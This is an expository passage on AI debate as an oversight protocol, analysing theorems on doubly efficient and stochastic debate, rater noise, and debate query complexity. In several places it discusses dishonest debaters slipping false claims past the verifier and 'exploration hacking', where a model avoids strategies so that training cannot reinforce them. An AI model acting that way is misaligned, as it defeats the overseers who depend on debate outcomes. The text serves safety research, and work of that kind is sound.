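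Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, do not rely on this. They sketch how a developer might argue that an AI research agent is safe to use inside a company. In their plan, every answer still goes through a debate during deployment, and the developer retrains the models at regular intervals in case they behave differently on new kinds of work. A program that simulates human judges decides these debates, so a person isn't needed each time, but the developer has to show that the simulation matches what people would say.

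### If neither debater is honest

All the soundness proofs above assume that B is honest. Suppose A records the false yes for abstract 612, and B names abstract 87, where A's answer is correct. V asks a rater about abstract 87, gets an answer that matches A's and outputs 1. V has followed the protocol and used its one human answer, but it has accepted a false claim. V would do little better by ignoring B and choosing an abstract at random, since it would find the false answer only one time in a thousand. The protocol therefore depends almost entirely on B to identify the false answer.

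In the theorems, "honest" also means competent, because the honest B has to run M correctly. A and B are often two copies of one model. If that model wrongly predicts that raters would say yes to abstract 612, A will write down the wrong answer and B will not catch it, even though neither has tried to deceive anyone.

Guan and colleagues object that debate assumes one of the two models is truthful, but people need oversight methods most when they do not know whether they can trust any of the models. Chen and colleagues raise the same concern. Both groups design protocols with a single untrusted prover, but these work only for restricted kinds of computation.

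Brown-Cohen and colleagues answer this kind of objection with a zero-sum game in which each prover's payoff is its probability of winning. The prover on the correct side has a strategy that runs within P_time and wins with probability at least c if that prover is A, or 1 − s if it is B. So B only has to try to win, whether or not it is truthful by disposition. When A's claim is false, B's surest way to win is to find the error, and covering for A would give it a lower payoff than it could have had.

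The argument is strong if the players reach an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only its own. All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same expected payoffs, so in the deterministic protocols V's verdict is correct at every equilibrium. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) applies this textbook result about payoffs to a different model of debate. The honest strategies also don't depend on what the opponent does. Li and colleagues say that training is more stable for such games than for games in which B's best strategy depends on A's, as it does in prover-estimator debate.

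None of this proves that training reaches an equilibrium. The argument, in Appendix C of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper, treats each input as a separate game, but a trained model plays all of them with one set of weights. It may do well on average and still lose on unusual inputs. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) treats learning to reach an equilibrium as a separate research problem, because a debate has too many possible arguments to list.

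*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of what can go wrong. The debaters answer the same yes-or-no question in every round and learn only the verifier's verdict, never the true answer. The Proposer picks an answer and one of two arguments. One argument makes the verifier announce the true answer whatever the Responder replies, and the other makes it repeat the Responder's reply. The Proposer starts with a random choice and changes it only after losing a round.

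Suppose the Responder always agrees with the Proposer. With probability 1/4, the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. The Proposer then never loses, never changes its choice and is wrong in every round, so the expected share of wrong answers is at least 1/4. Lechner and colleagues show that this Responder is still optimal when Responders are judged by their worst-case number of losses. Every Responder loses every round against a Proposer whose argument cannot be refuted, so all Responders have the same worst case.

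If the Responder is instead judged only on rounds it could have won, its best strategy is to contradict the Proposer every time, and the expected total number of wrong answers falls to at most 1.5. This change does not always help. In another example, debaters that follow the improved standard can still be wrong half the time, while two debaters that cooperate make at most one mistake.

These examples are less damaging to doubly efficient debate than they may seem. Their debaters do not know the verifier's rule, whereas A and B know M and can predict O. A Responder that always agrees also loses rounds it could win, and ordinary training on wins and losses would tend to correct that. The examples still show that a game can reward the truth at equilibrium while debaters that are optimal by a reasonable-sounding standard keep giving wrong answers.

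Buhl and colleagues therefore include in their sketch a separate claim that training has come close to an equilibrium. Of the obstacles to this, they worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, B might never dispute a certain kind of answer and so never learn that such disputes win. They propose one test that holds A fixed and trains B further. If A's winnings then drop sharply, B had been missing objections it could have made. They say that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model has tried its best strategies, and call this a major gap in their argument.

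## When human answers vary

The one-answer protocols assume that all raters would give the same answer. But if 70 of every 100 raters say abstract 612 bears on how students learn and 30 say it doesn't, A has no single correct bit to write in the transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore extend the model to a stochastic oracle, which may answer the same question differently each time.

### A new random answer for every query

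A stochastic oracle answers 1 to a question z with a fixed probability, written P[O(z) = 1], and otherwise answers 0. Each query gets a new, independent answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues interpret this as picking a person at random and asking for their judgment. They point out that developers already model human ratings this way when they train language models on comparisons between two responses. The probability of a 1 can be estimated by repeating the question, which would be useless with a fixed oracle.

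M's output is now random too. M decides a language L if it outputs 1 with probability above 2/3 when x is in L and below 1/3 when x is not in L. A claims that the probability is at least 2/3, and B disputes this. If the probability lies between 1/3 and 2/3, M doesn't determine whether x is in L, and the theorems give no guarantee.

### How small errors add up

The debaters now have to predict probabilities, and their slight errors can add up over a long computation. The machine M that asks about each of the 2,000 clauses of a lease outputs 1 only if every answer is yes. If every rater approves every clause, M certainly outputs 1. But if the probability of approval is 0.9995 for each clause, M outputs 1 only about 37% of the time. An error of 0.0005 per clause, too small to notice in any one clause, can therefore change M's most likely output from 1 to 0.

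Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by restricting M. For a number K > 0, M is K-Lipschitz at oracle O if, for every other oracle O′, the following holds:

max over x of |P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · max over z of |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|

(The paper uses suprema, which cover cases where the values approach a limit without reaching it.) For example, if K is 2 and no answer probability changes by more than one percentage point, the output probability changes by less than two points. K is never much larger than T, the number of steps, because we can replace O with O′ one step at a time. This takes at most T replacements, and each shifts the output probability by at most the largest difference between the two oracles.

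Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two statistics about a population's answers to a yes-or-no question. The mean hardly changes if a few answers are wrong, but any single error flips the XOR, which is 1 if the number of yes answers is odd. If each of 1,000 answers has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the XOR is right only about 57% of the time. They argue that asking for such a statistic is almost meaningless, because any real estimate of human opinion contains small errors. This is convincing for the XOR, which nobody needs to know about raters, but less convincing for the lease, where a landlord has good reason to want every clause to be right.

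### A debate about probabilities

In the stochastic protocol, A and B build the transcript together, one entry at a time. Round t goes as follows.

1. A states a probability p̂, which should be the probability that entry t is 1, given the earlier entries that M reads at this step.
2. A and B draw a random number between 0 and 1. Each asks an independent copy of the other for a number, and they add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part.
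3. If the result is at most p̂, entry t becomes 1. Otherwise it becomes 0.
4. B may abort the debate, and should do so if A has broken the rules.

If B aborts, V samples the disputed step r times and calculates the share of 1s. V outputs 0 if this share differs from p̂ by 1/(4d) or more, where d is 150K rounded up, and 1 otherwise. If B never aborts, V outputs the last entry without consulting anyone.

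The joint draw stops either side from choosing the answers. If A alone chose them, it could correctly state a probability of 3/4 and then write down whichever answer helped its case. Instead, each side picks a number, and the draw is the fractional part of their sum, so 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33. The result is uniformly random if at least one of the numbers is uniformly random and independent of the other. The copies cannot communicate, so a dishonest debater cannot see the honest one's number before choosing its own.

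In the caffeine review, suppose A states a probability of 3/4 that a rater would find a clear methodological flaw in a certain study, the draw is 0.33, and A discards the study. B aborts. V then sends the question to raters, and A wins if the share who see the flaw is within V's tolerance of 3/4. If K is 1, that tolerance is 1/600, so the share has to fall between about 74.83% and 75.17%.

V checks the stated probability and ignores the drawn entry. If 90% of raters see the flaw, A loses, even though most of them agree that the study should be dropped. If A's probability is right, B gains almost nothing by aborting after an unfavorable draw. When the disputed step is ordinary computation, the correct probability is 0 or 1, and V needs no rater.

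### Why the honest side usually wins

Theorem 6.2 gives a (O(K² T log T), O(K² + l log T), O(K²))-debate protocol with cross-examination for any language that a K-Lipschitz machine decides in time T with queries of length l. Completeness is 3/5 and soundness is 2/5, so the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. V makes O(K²) queries, so the number grows with T only if K does.

If B never aborts, the debate amounts to one run of M that uses A's stated probabilities instead of the real ones. If each stated probability is within 1/d of the real one, M has in effect run with a nearby oracle O′, and the Lipschitz condition limits the change in M's output probability to K/d, which is at most 1/150.

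The proof makes this precise by induction backward from the last round, where V outputs the last entry. For each earlier round, the proof shows that V's probability of outputting 1 is close to the probability that M would output 1 if it continued from the current transcript with some oracle within 1/d of O. Moving back one round changes at most one of that oracle's probabilities and adds an error of at most 1/(50T), so the errors from all T rounds total at most 1/50.

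In the completeness proof, an honest A estimates each probability from enough predicted answers to be within 1/(8d) of the truth, except with probability 1/(50T). If B aborts, V's own estimate is also within 1/(8d) of the truth with probability above 49/50. The two estimates then differ by less than 1/(4d), so A passes. V therefore accepts a true claim with probability at least (2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)², or about 0.63.

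For soundness, an honest B makes its own estimates and aborts if A's probability differs from its own by 1/(2d) or more. The outcome then depends on how far A's probability is from the true probability.

| Error in A's probability | What B does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3/(8d) | Almost never aborts | The run continues with a tolerable error |
| From 3/(8d) to 3/(4d) | May or may not abort | If B aborts, V very probably rejects. If not, the error is still below 1/d |
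| 3/(4d) or more | Almost always aborts | V very probably rejects |

The possible errors add up to 1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5, so each debate has a 60% chance of success. By a standard calculation, a developer who wants the verdict to be right 99% of the time can take the majority of about 130 debates.

The printed proof has a gap if M asks the same question more than once. The proof combines A's stated probabilities into a single oracle O′, but A may state different probabilities for the same question at different steps. Suppose M asks one question repeatedly and outputs 1 only if yes answers are slightly more common in odd rounds than in even ones. Over many rounds, M is very unlikely to output 1 with any single oracle, so it counts as insensitive. But A can overstate the probability of yes in odd rounds and understate it in even rounds, always by too little for B to abort. With enough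 rounds, A will usually win with a false claim.

The theorem can be repaired by requiring the Lipschitz condition to hold even when O′ may change from step to step. This makes no difference for votes and checklists with a fixed set of questions. In those cases, a yes can only push the output toward 1, so A gains most by shifting every probability in the same direction.

### Twenty million answers

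If B aborts at an oracle query, V needs r = 192 d² ln 100 answers. For K = 1, d is 150 and r is about 19.9 million, calculated from the constants in the paper's proof, which are not optimized to be small. A machine that makes a single oracle query and outputs the answer has K essentially equal to 1, and running it in full takes one answer. At two minutes each, 19.9 million answers would take one person about 400 years of full-time work.

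Most of these answers are needed to make V's estimate precise enough. Estimating a probability to within an error of e takes on the order of 1/e² samples, and V's estimate has to be within 1/(8d), or 1/1,200 when K is 1. Since d is proportional to K, the number of answers grows with K². The honest debaters need even more precision, because they must be right in every round. In the proof, they draw about 80 million predicted answers for each question in a run of a million steps with K = 1. A model that can output its probability directly would not need to draw these samples.

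The constant can be much smaller. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, is sharper than the bound in the proof. If the developer uses it and sets d to 20K, which allows the output probability to shift by 1/20, V needs about 59,000 answers for K = 1, which is still a lot for one question. The proof still guarantees that A wins with a true claim at least 59% of the time and that B defeats a false one at least 55% of the time.

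The paper's 2024 version, published at the machine learning conference ICML, has the same values of d and r. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked Theorem 6.2 in Lean, mainly to learn the language. They advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean code, whose constants differ from the printed ones. The figure of 19.9 million therefore applies only to the printed protocol.

The formal proof covers a slightly different protocol. The code posted in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) uses a built-in random draw instead of the two numbers from A and B, and B must accept or reject A's probability before the draw. The code also gives both success probabilities as 3/5, since a soundness of 2/5 means that B defeats a false claim with probability at least 3/5. Irving said, in reply to a question from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, that these probabilities only had to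 exceed one half.

According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the documentation for the code, the formal result covers correctness but not memory use, and counts only oracle queries as time. It requires the Lipschitz condition only for the input under debate, whereas the paper requires it for all inputs at once. The narrower requirement helps with votes, because a landslide is much less sensitive to small errors than a close result. Under the paper's definition, one close vote among the possible inputs raises K for all of them.

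### Which tasks benefit

In a vote over m items, M outputs 1 if at least half the answers are yes. If raters say yes 60% of the time on average, the margin is 10 percentage points. When m is large, an error of less than 10 points in every probability leaves the result almost unchanged, while a larger error can reverse it. K is therefore near 1/0.1 = 10, and it stays near 10 as m grows.

By contrast, K is about m when a check requires all m items to pass. If every item is nearly certain to pass, lowering each probability by a tiny amount e lowers the chance that all of them pass by about m times e. The calculations below use the printed constants.

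| Task | Approximate K | Answers to settle one dispute | Answers in a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 1 | 19.9 million | 1 |
| Vote on 1,000 items with a 10-point margin | At most 10 | At most 2 billion | 1,000 |
| All 2,000 clauses must pass, one rater each | 2,000 | 80 trillion | 2,000 |
| All 2,000 clauses must pass, majority of 25 raters each | 7.3 | 1.1 billion | 50,000 |

In the last row, each rater approves a good clause with probability 0.9. If M used only one rater per clause, a perfect lease would almost never pass, because 0.9 to the power 2,000 is practically zero. Using 25 raters per clause makes M reliable and lowers K from about 2,000 to 7.3. Designing M well can therefore remove most of the sensitivity. But in every row, the protocol needs far more answers than a full run. With these constants, the vote would have to cover about 2 billion items before the protocol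 saved any human work.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that the theorem gives real savings when K = o(√T), meaning that K² grows more slowly than T. But T counts all of M's steps, including those spent writing out questions. In the check with one rater per clause, T is about 4.8 million if each question is 2,400 bits long. K² is 4 million, which is less than T but far more than M's 2,000 questions. To save human work, K² has to be small compared with the number of questions in a full run.

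A plain vote with a clear margin doesn't need debate. V can pick about 130 items at random, ask one rater about each, and get the right result 99% of the time when the margin is 10 points. The theorem is more useful when later questions depend on earlier answers, because V then cannot pick a random question without first carrying out much of the run. In the caffeine plan, for example, the statistical analysis depends on which studies remain after the earlier steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not estimate K for this plan or explain how to find it for instructions written in ordinary language. If a developer guesses K too low, V's tolerance will be too wide, and A may be able to change the result through errors that V accepts.

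If raters mostly agree, a developer can avoid nearly all of this work by defining O(z) as the answer that most raters would give. That answer is a fixed bit, so the developer can use the protocol in which B names one false entry. V asks 25 raters about that entry, and if 90% of all raters agree, the majority of the 25 will be wrong in fewer than one in a million disputes. This works less well on questions that divide raters almost evenly. If they split 51 to 49, V would need more than 13,000 answers to identify the majority with 99% confidence, and a dishonest debater has an incentive to look for such questions.

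According to Buhl and colleagues, the later prover-estimator protocol also requires that small variations in the input probabilities have little effect on the computation.

### When A proposes the plan

Theorem 7.2 extends the result to tasks where A has to find a solution as well as defend it. It applies to the class MA relative to O, the randomized counterpart of NP. Some witness w makes M output 1 with probability above 2/3 if the instance is a yes instance, and every witness leaves that probability below 1/3 if it is a no instance. As in the deterministic case, A starts by stating a witness. The debaters then run the stochastic protocol. The bounds are the same as in Theorem 6.2 and exclude the time needed to find the witness.

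Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply this to the version of the caffeine review in which A proposes its own plan. The plan and its justification are the witness, and M checks every step before executing the plan.

Read literally, this check requires every item to pass, so K grows with the number of steps in the justification. M would need a safeguard such as a majority vote on each step to keep K small. The bound on K must also hold for every witness that A might propose. Otherwise a dishonest A could write a plan whose steps are all borderline, so that small errors in the stated probabilities decide the outcome.

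### Independent answers from different people

The model treats each answer as if it came from a new person chosen at random, and the theorem covers only that case. In an ordinary review, one person answers many questions, so the answers are related. Suppose half of all raters call every abstract relevant and the other half call none relevant. M asks about 1,000 abstracts and outputs 1 if at least 400 answers are yes. If one rater answers everything, the count is either 0 or 1,000, and M outputs 1 half the time. If a new rater answers each question, the count is close to 500, and M almost always outputs 1. The probability of a yes on each question is one half in both cases, so the difference comes from whether the same rater answers them all.

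A developer is also likely to have a fixed pool of raters, perhaps 200 people. If O stands for a random member of that pool and each person would always give the same answer to a given question, V can find the exact probability by asking all 200 people instead of taking millions of samples. Even the check of 2,000 clauses would then take less work than a full run. But the result would represent the opinion of those 200 people, and A and B would have to predict the pool's answers very accurately.

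Answers from different people can also be correlated. The raters may have had the same training, or may all have read the same news story about caffeine. If each pair of answers has a correlation of ρ, n answers carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.01, any number of answers is equivalent to at most 100 independent ones. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post by a 14-year-old who asked specialists to check it, applies this formula to the majority votes in prover-estimator debate. The post also points out that nobody can detect the correlation by examining answers one at a time, because each source's error rate looks normal.

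By the same formula, an honest A can fail V's test in the stochastic protocol. Suppose the long-run share of raters who see a flaw is 3/4, and A correctly says so. If ρ is 0.01, the share on any one day will typically differ from 3/4 by about four percentage points, even with 20 million answers. V tolerates a difference of only a sixth of a percentage point, so an honest A would pass about 3% of the time, assuming roughly normal variation. A dishonest B could then win almost every debate by aborting. The developer would have to spread the questions over different days and groups of raters, or choose an M that tolerates larger errors.

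Even when answers are independent, a 3/4 probability of yes can have different explanations. Three quarters of raters may be certain that the study has a flaw while the rest are certain that it doesn't, or every rater may be unsure and say yes three times out of four. The oracle is the same in both cases, and so is V's verdict. But more information might change the answers of unsure raters without settling a firm disagreement about what counts as a flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest future work on distinguishing inherent randomness from a lack of knowledge. Sampling more answers also doesn't correct a mistake that most raters share, and only gives a more precise estimate of how common the mistake is.

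## A judge who reads everything and a verifier who asks a few questions

In doubly efficient debate, the verifier reads a small part of the debate and relies on people for judgment. In Irving and colleagues' 2018 model, the judge is an algorithm that reads the whole question and the whole debate without human input. Both judges are weaker than the debaters. The algorithm has all the information it needs and lacks only the time to compute the answer, while a verifier with a human-judgment oracle also lacks information, because the right answer depends on what people would say.

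### The whole-input judge

The 2018 model replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H that outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins. The debaters have unlimited computing power. The questions they can settle in front of H depend on how many statements they may make.

Without debate, H can decide only questions in P. If Alice can supply a witness for H to check, H can decide questions in NP. If Bob can then reply, the range grows again. Suppose the question is whether a railway can have a timetable that still connects every town no matter which ten trains break down. Alice names a timetable, Bob names ten trains, and H checks the remaining connections. Alice can be sure of winning only if some timetable still connects every town whichever trains Bob picks. Such questions belong to the class Σ₂P, and each further statement moves up one level in the polynomial hierarchy. If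 the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate decides exactly the questions in PSPACE.

The halving protocol shows why debate reaches all of PSPACE. Take a machine whose whole configuration, including its memory, fits into 300 bits. It has at most 2³⁰⁰ possible configurations, and it runs forever if it ever repeats one, so a run that ends must end within 2³⁰⁰ steps, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. If Alice and Bob keep halving the disputed run, only one step remains after 300 rounds, and H checks it. H has read about 90,000 bits. (The proof by Irving and colleagues is shorter because it starts from a textbook theorem that turns any PSPACE question into an alternating series of choices.)

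Conversely, no debate of this kind can decide a problem outside PSPACE, because an algorithm with polynomial memory can work out who would win. It tries the possible debates one after another, keeps only the current one in memory, and reuses the space when it backs up to try a different reply.

The PSPACE result is older than AI debate. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* credits it to Chandra and Stockmeyer, who published it in 1976. Irving and colleagues added the comparison with machine learning, in which games between agents correspond to the levels above NP. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Barnes and Christiano showed in 2020 that cross-examination extends debate further, to NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have witnesses that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

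In the PSPACE theorem, the designer can choose a suitable H for each problem. In the dispute about primes, for example, H adds up counts and tests one number. The theorem therefore does not show that a debate in front of any particular judge favors the truth. Irving and colleagues suggest giving human judges an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." A person who follows that instruction is not carrying out a known algorithm, so the theorem supports using such a judge, but only by analogy.

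### Missing time and missing information

Anyone with H's code and enough time can compute its verdict on every possible debate, and so work out which side would win. With more time, H could therefore have found by itself anything the debaters give it. In the example with 300 bits, H could have found the answer by running the machine to the end, if it could have waited 2³⁰⁰ steps.

More computing time would not help a verifier that depends on human judgment. Suppose psychologists would say that 450 of the 1,000 caffeine abstracts bear on how students learn, and chemists would say that only 350 do. M outputs 1 if at least 400 answers are yes, so it outputs 1 with the psychologists as its oracle and 0 with the chemists. The abstracts and instructions are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them, however long, can reveal which output is correct. The correct output depends on whose judgment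 O represents, and the verifier has to get that information from a query or from what the debaters have learned about the raters.

A judge can also both read the whole debate and query an oracle. *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE* (Russell and Sundaram, 1993) studies this case with a polynomial-time verifier. For every oracle, such debates decide exactly the problems that a machine with polynomial memory can decide with the same oracle. But the verifier may ask the oracle polynomially many questions, so the theorem doesn't limit the human work to a few answers.

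Irving and colleagues recognized that a question may be too large for anyone to read, such as one about a ten-billion-pixel picture of the sky or the whole internet. They therefore let the debaters reveal small parts of it. They tested this on images of handwritten digits, with a trained classifier as the judge. The debaters took turns revealing pixels, and the judge saw only those pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. A debater could choose which pixel to show but could not change its value. Irving and colleagues consider this restriction essential, because nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden.

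### Debate query complexity

*Debate is efficient with your time* measures how little of the input and the debate a verifier can read and still reach the right verdict. A function f takes an n-bit input x and outputs 0 or 1. A argues that f(x) = 1 and B argues that f(x) = 0, and they take turns writing bits. The verifier then reads bits of x and of the debate one at a time, and can use what it has read to choose where to look next. The debate query complexity of f, or DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits the verifier must read for the debater on the correct side to have a winning strategy.

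The definition counts every bit the verifier reads, including bits of the input. It does not limit the length of the debate or the debaters' computing power, and it includes no human-judgment oracle.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the debaters know x. One passage describes x as known to the verifier but not to the debaters, while a later one describes both debaters as seeing x. Only the later description fits the mathematics, because the formal definition lets an honest debater's moves depend on x, and in the proofs A computes f from x. The verifier starts without x, and each bit it reads adds to its work.

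**The lower bound.** Suppose the verifier inspects b bits. It always reads the same position first. The second position can depend on the bit it has just read, so there are two possibilities, and then four for the third. Over all possible inputs and debates, it can read at most 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^(b−1) = 2^b − 1 different positions. If some input bit is not among them, changing that bit cannot change any verdict, so it cannot change who wins under best play. A function that depends on all n input bits therefore requires 2^b − 1 ≥ n, so b must exceed log₂ n. With 1,024 input bits, the verifier must inspect at least 11 bits.

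A circuit for f is a network of gates that each take two bits and output one, and its size is the number of gates. Theorem 6 shows the upper bound DQC(f) ≤ log(size) + 3 with the following protocol.

1. A writes down the output of every gate.
2. B names one gate.
3. The verifier reads the gate's number, the value A gave for it, and the two bits that feed into it. B wins if A's value does not follow from those two bits, or if B named the final gate and A's value there is 0. Otherwise A wins.

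If f(x) = 1, an honest A writes the true values, and B has no gate to name that would win. If f(x) = 0, A must either write 0 at the final gate, which B then names, or write a false value somewhere. In that case B names the first false value, just as it would in a transcript. (In the paper, the debater who writes the gate values argues for 0. Swapping the roles doesn't change the count.)

For example, the parity of a 1,024-bit string x is 1 if x has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. A circuit can compute it with XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ. The first layer has 512 gates, the next has 256, and so on down to one gate, for a total of 1,023. Suppose x contains 500 ones, so its parity is 0, but A claims that it is 1. A writes the correct values for the first layer, writes 1 instead of 0 at gate 600 in the second layer, and computes the remaining gates correctly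 from the values it has written. B names gate 600. The verifier reads the 10-bit gate number, the 1 that A wrote there, and the two first-layer values that feed the gate, which are both 1. The XOR of 1 and 1 is 0, so B wins.

The verifier has inspected 13 bits. Without a debate, it would have to read all 1,024, because changing any one of them changes the parity. The lower bound is 11, so this protocol is within two bits of the best possible. (The paper defines circuit size with AND and OR gates, which would roughly triple the number of gates and add two bits, but the proof works for any two-input gates.) Parity's sensitivity to small errors doesn't matter here because the input bits, unlike the answers of raters who disagree, are fixed, and the verifier can read them without error.

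For some functions, the verifier can read fewer bits. Theorem 5 shows that DQC(f) is at most one more than the depth of the circuit, the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output. The debaters start at the output and work back toward the inputs. If the output of an AND gate is 0, at least one of its inputs is 0, and B names it. If the output of an OR gate is 1, at least one of its inputs is 1, and A names it. After one choice per level, they reach a single input bit, which the verifier reads. For example, a tree of AND gates that decides whether 1,024 checks all passed has depth 10. B uses 10 choices to point to a check that it says failed, and the verifier reads those choices and the result of that check. The total is 11 bits, which matches the lower bound exactly.

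The paper states this theorem for circuits of any kind, but its proof covers only AND and OR gates. For parity, the standard circuit built from those gates has depth 20, and the bound is 21 bits, so listing all the gates is better.

### Cross-examining the verifier

The debaters can also apply the gate protocol to the verifier's own computation. Suppose they hold an ordinary debate in front of a judge such as H, and a circuit with m gates computes H's verdict. Instead of H reading the whole debate, A adds a list of the values of all m gates, and B names one that is wrong. A simpler verifier then checks that gate by reading log m + 3 bits. This is the paper's Cross-Examination Lemma.

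Cross-examination works well only once. If the simpler verifier reads b bits, it may need a circuit of up to about 2^b gates, so cross-examining it again would produce a verifier that reads about b + 3 bits.

The lemma leads to the paper's main result, Theorem 9:

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}

PSPACE/poly contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory and an advice string of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the input. The advice is necessary because DQC allows the verifiers for different input lengths to be unrelated, and no single program has to be able to produce them all.

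The proof that every problem in PSPACE/poly has a small DQC starts with an ordinary debate, in which the judge reads the whole input. For some constant c, a circuit with at most n^c gates computes this judge's verdict on inputs of length n. Cross-examining the circuit requires the verifier to read at most c log n + 3 bits.

For the other direction, suppose a verifier reads only a log n bits, for some constant a. By the counting argument for the lower bound, there are fewer than n^a positions it could ever read. The debaters can skip all other rounds, since an honest debater can imagine a reply to its own move and continue from there, so the debate shrinks to polynomial length. A table of polynomial size can list which position the verifier reads after each possible sequence of bits, and its final verdict. With that table as advice, a polynomial-time judge can decide the debate, so the problem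 is in PSPACE/poly.

The number of queries depends on the complexity of the problem, so *Debate is efficient with your time* is too optimistic when it concludes that an input of a million bits always needs only around 20. When n is a million, a circuit with n gates gives 23 queries, one with n² gates gives 43, and one with n³ gates gives 63, which are all still small. But for problems outside PSPACE/poly, no constant multiple of log n is enough, and a counting argument shows that most functions of n bits need nearly n queries.

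The theorem also doesn't limit the debaters' work. For a hard problem in PSPACE, an honest debater may need exponential time to find its moves. But if f has a polynomial-size circuit, both honest debaters only have to evaluate it, so realistic systems could run the gate protocol. The paper leaves open how the number of bits changes in general when the debaters have limited computing power.

### Randomness and circuit size

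Choosing positions at random does not let the verifier read far fewer bits. By Theorem 13, if f depends on all n bits, a randomized verifier with an error of at most 1/3 must still read at least log n − 3 of them. For parity on 1,024 bits, that is at least 7.

For each position i, the proof takes two inputs that differ only in bit i and have different outputs. A plays honestly as if the input were the one with output 1, and B plays honestly as if it were the other. The resulting debate could occur with either input, so the verifier can tell the inputs apart only by reading bit i. For any outcome of its coin tosses, a verifier that reads fewer than log n − 3 bits can reach fewer than n/8 positions. It therefore gives both inputs the same verdict for at least 7/8 of the pairs, and is wrong about one input in each of those pairs. If each input is equally likely, the chance of an error is at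 least 7/16, which is more than 1/3.

Theorem 14 shows how to remove randomness from a verifier that reads q bits. If the input and the debate have N bits in total, a deterministic verifier needs to read fewer than q + log N + 10 bits. When N is a million, it reads at most 30 more bits than the randomized verifier.

Proving a stronger lower bound on DQC would be very hard. Since DQC is at most log(size) + 3, a proof that a problem in NP needs at least log n + 6 bits would imply that the problem's smallest circuit has at least 8n gates. The paper states this consequence for NP in one place and for P in others, and the calculation works for both. The best lower bound proved for an explicit problem is only about 5n, although most theorists expect that some problems in NP need circuits far larger than 8n.

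### Constant and logarithmic costs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a debate needs only a constant number of human answers, while *Debate is efficient with your time* proves that reading on the order of log n bits is enough and that most interesting functions need at least log n. These results are compatible because they count different things. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count oracle queries, where a person reads and answers a question of length l, and each query counts as one regardless of its length. DQC, the measure in the second paper, counts each bit read and doesn't involve anyone answering questions.

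The review of 1,000 abstracts, each 960 bits long, can be written as a circuit that combines human judgment with ordinary computation. Each abstract has an oracle gate, which takes its 960 bits and outputs the rater's answer. Ordinary gates count the answers, with about five gates per answer, so the circuit has roughly 6,000 gates and B needs 13 bits to name one. If B names an oracle gate, the verifier reads the abstract and the answer that A recorded, and asks a rater the question.

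| | 1,000 abstracts | 1,000,000 abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Bits to name a gate | 13 | 23 |
| Bits in the question | 960 | 960 |
| Recorded answer | 1 | 1 |
| Total bits read | 974 | 984 |
| Human answers | 1 | 1 |

The number of human answers stays constant while the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the task. Doubly efficient debate has the same pattern, since each location in the transcript takes about log T bits to write. (The circuit also prevents a trick that the printed protocol for Turing machines allows, in which B sends the verifier to the wrong entries. The wiring determines which bits feed into each gate.)

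*Debate is efficient with your time* treats the logarithmic number of bits read as the amount of human oversight required, but a program can do the verifier's work in the paper's protocols. Most of the bits only identify where to look, and the final check is a lookup in a four-row table. People are needed only when a gate represents their judgment, and the paper's model has no such gates. The paper leaves as an open problem how questions about human values would affect the count.

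The debaters also cannot reduce the 960 bits by questioning the rater. The gate protocol works on a known algorithm because A can write down the algorithm's intermediate values, but an oracle's answer has no intermediate values. If A predicts that the rater will say yes and B predicts no, a person has to read the entire question.

The same difficulty arises if the judge is a person who reads the entire debate. Suppose A claims that a careful reader would side with A, and B denies it. Checking this requires somebody to read the whole debate, which is the work the verifier was supposed to avoid. So M has to split the judgment into short questions beforehand.

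A language model acting as the judge could be either a known computation or an oracle, depending on what the debaters can access. If they have its weights, its verdict is a long but known calculation. The verifier could check a circuit of 10¹⁵ gates by reading 53 bits, though A would have to write out 10¹⁵ values. If the debaters can only send the model text and read its replies, it is an oracle, even though its developer could inspect every step. *Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open how the number of bits changes when the verifier is opaque in this way.

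### Debates that a busy voter can check

Theorists studied verifiers that read only a few bits of a debate long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagine a voter who has time to hear only a few bits of a debate between two candidates. They prove that if the candidates agree on the right format, the voter can still tell with near certainty who won.

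In this model, the verifier knows the input x and tosses on the order of log n coins to choose a constant number of positions in the debate. It reads only those positions. If x is in L, the debater who says so can always make the verifier accept. If x is not in L, the opponent can keep the probability of acceptance below a fixed limit. These debates decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

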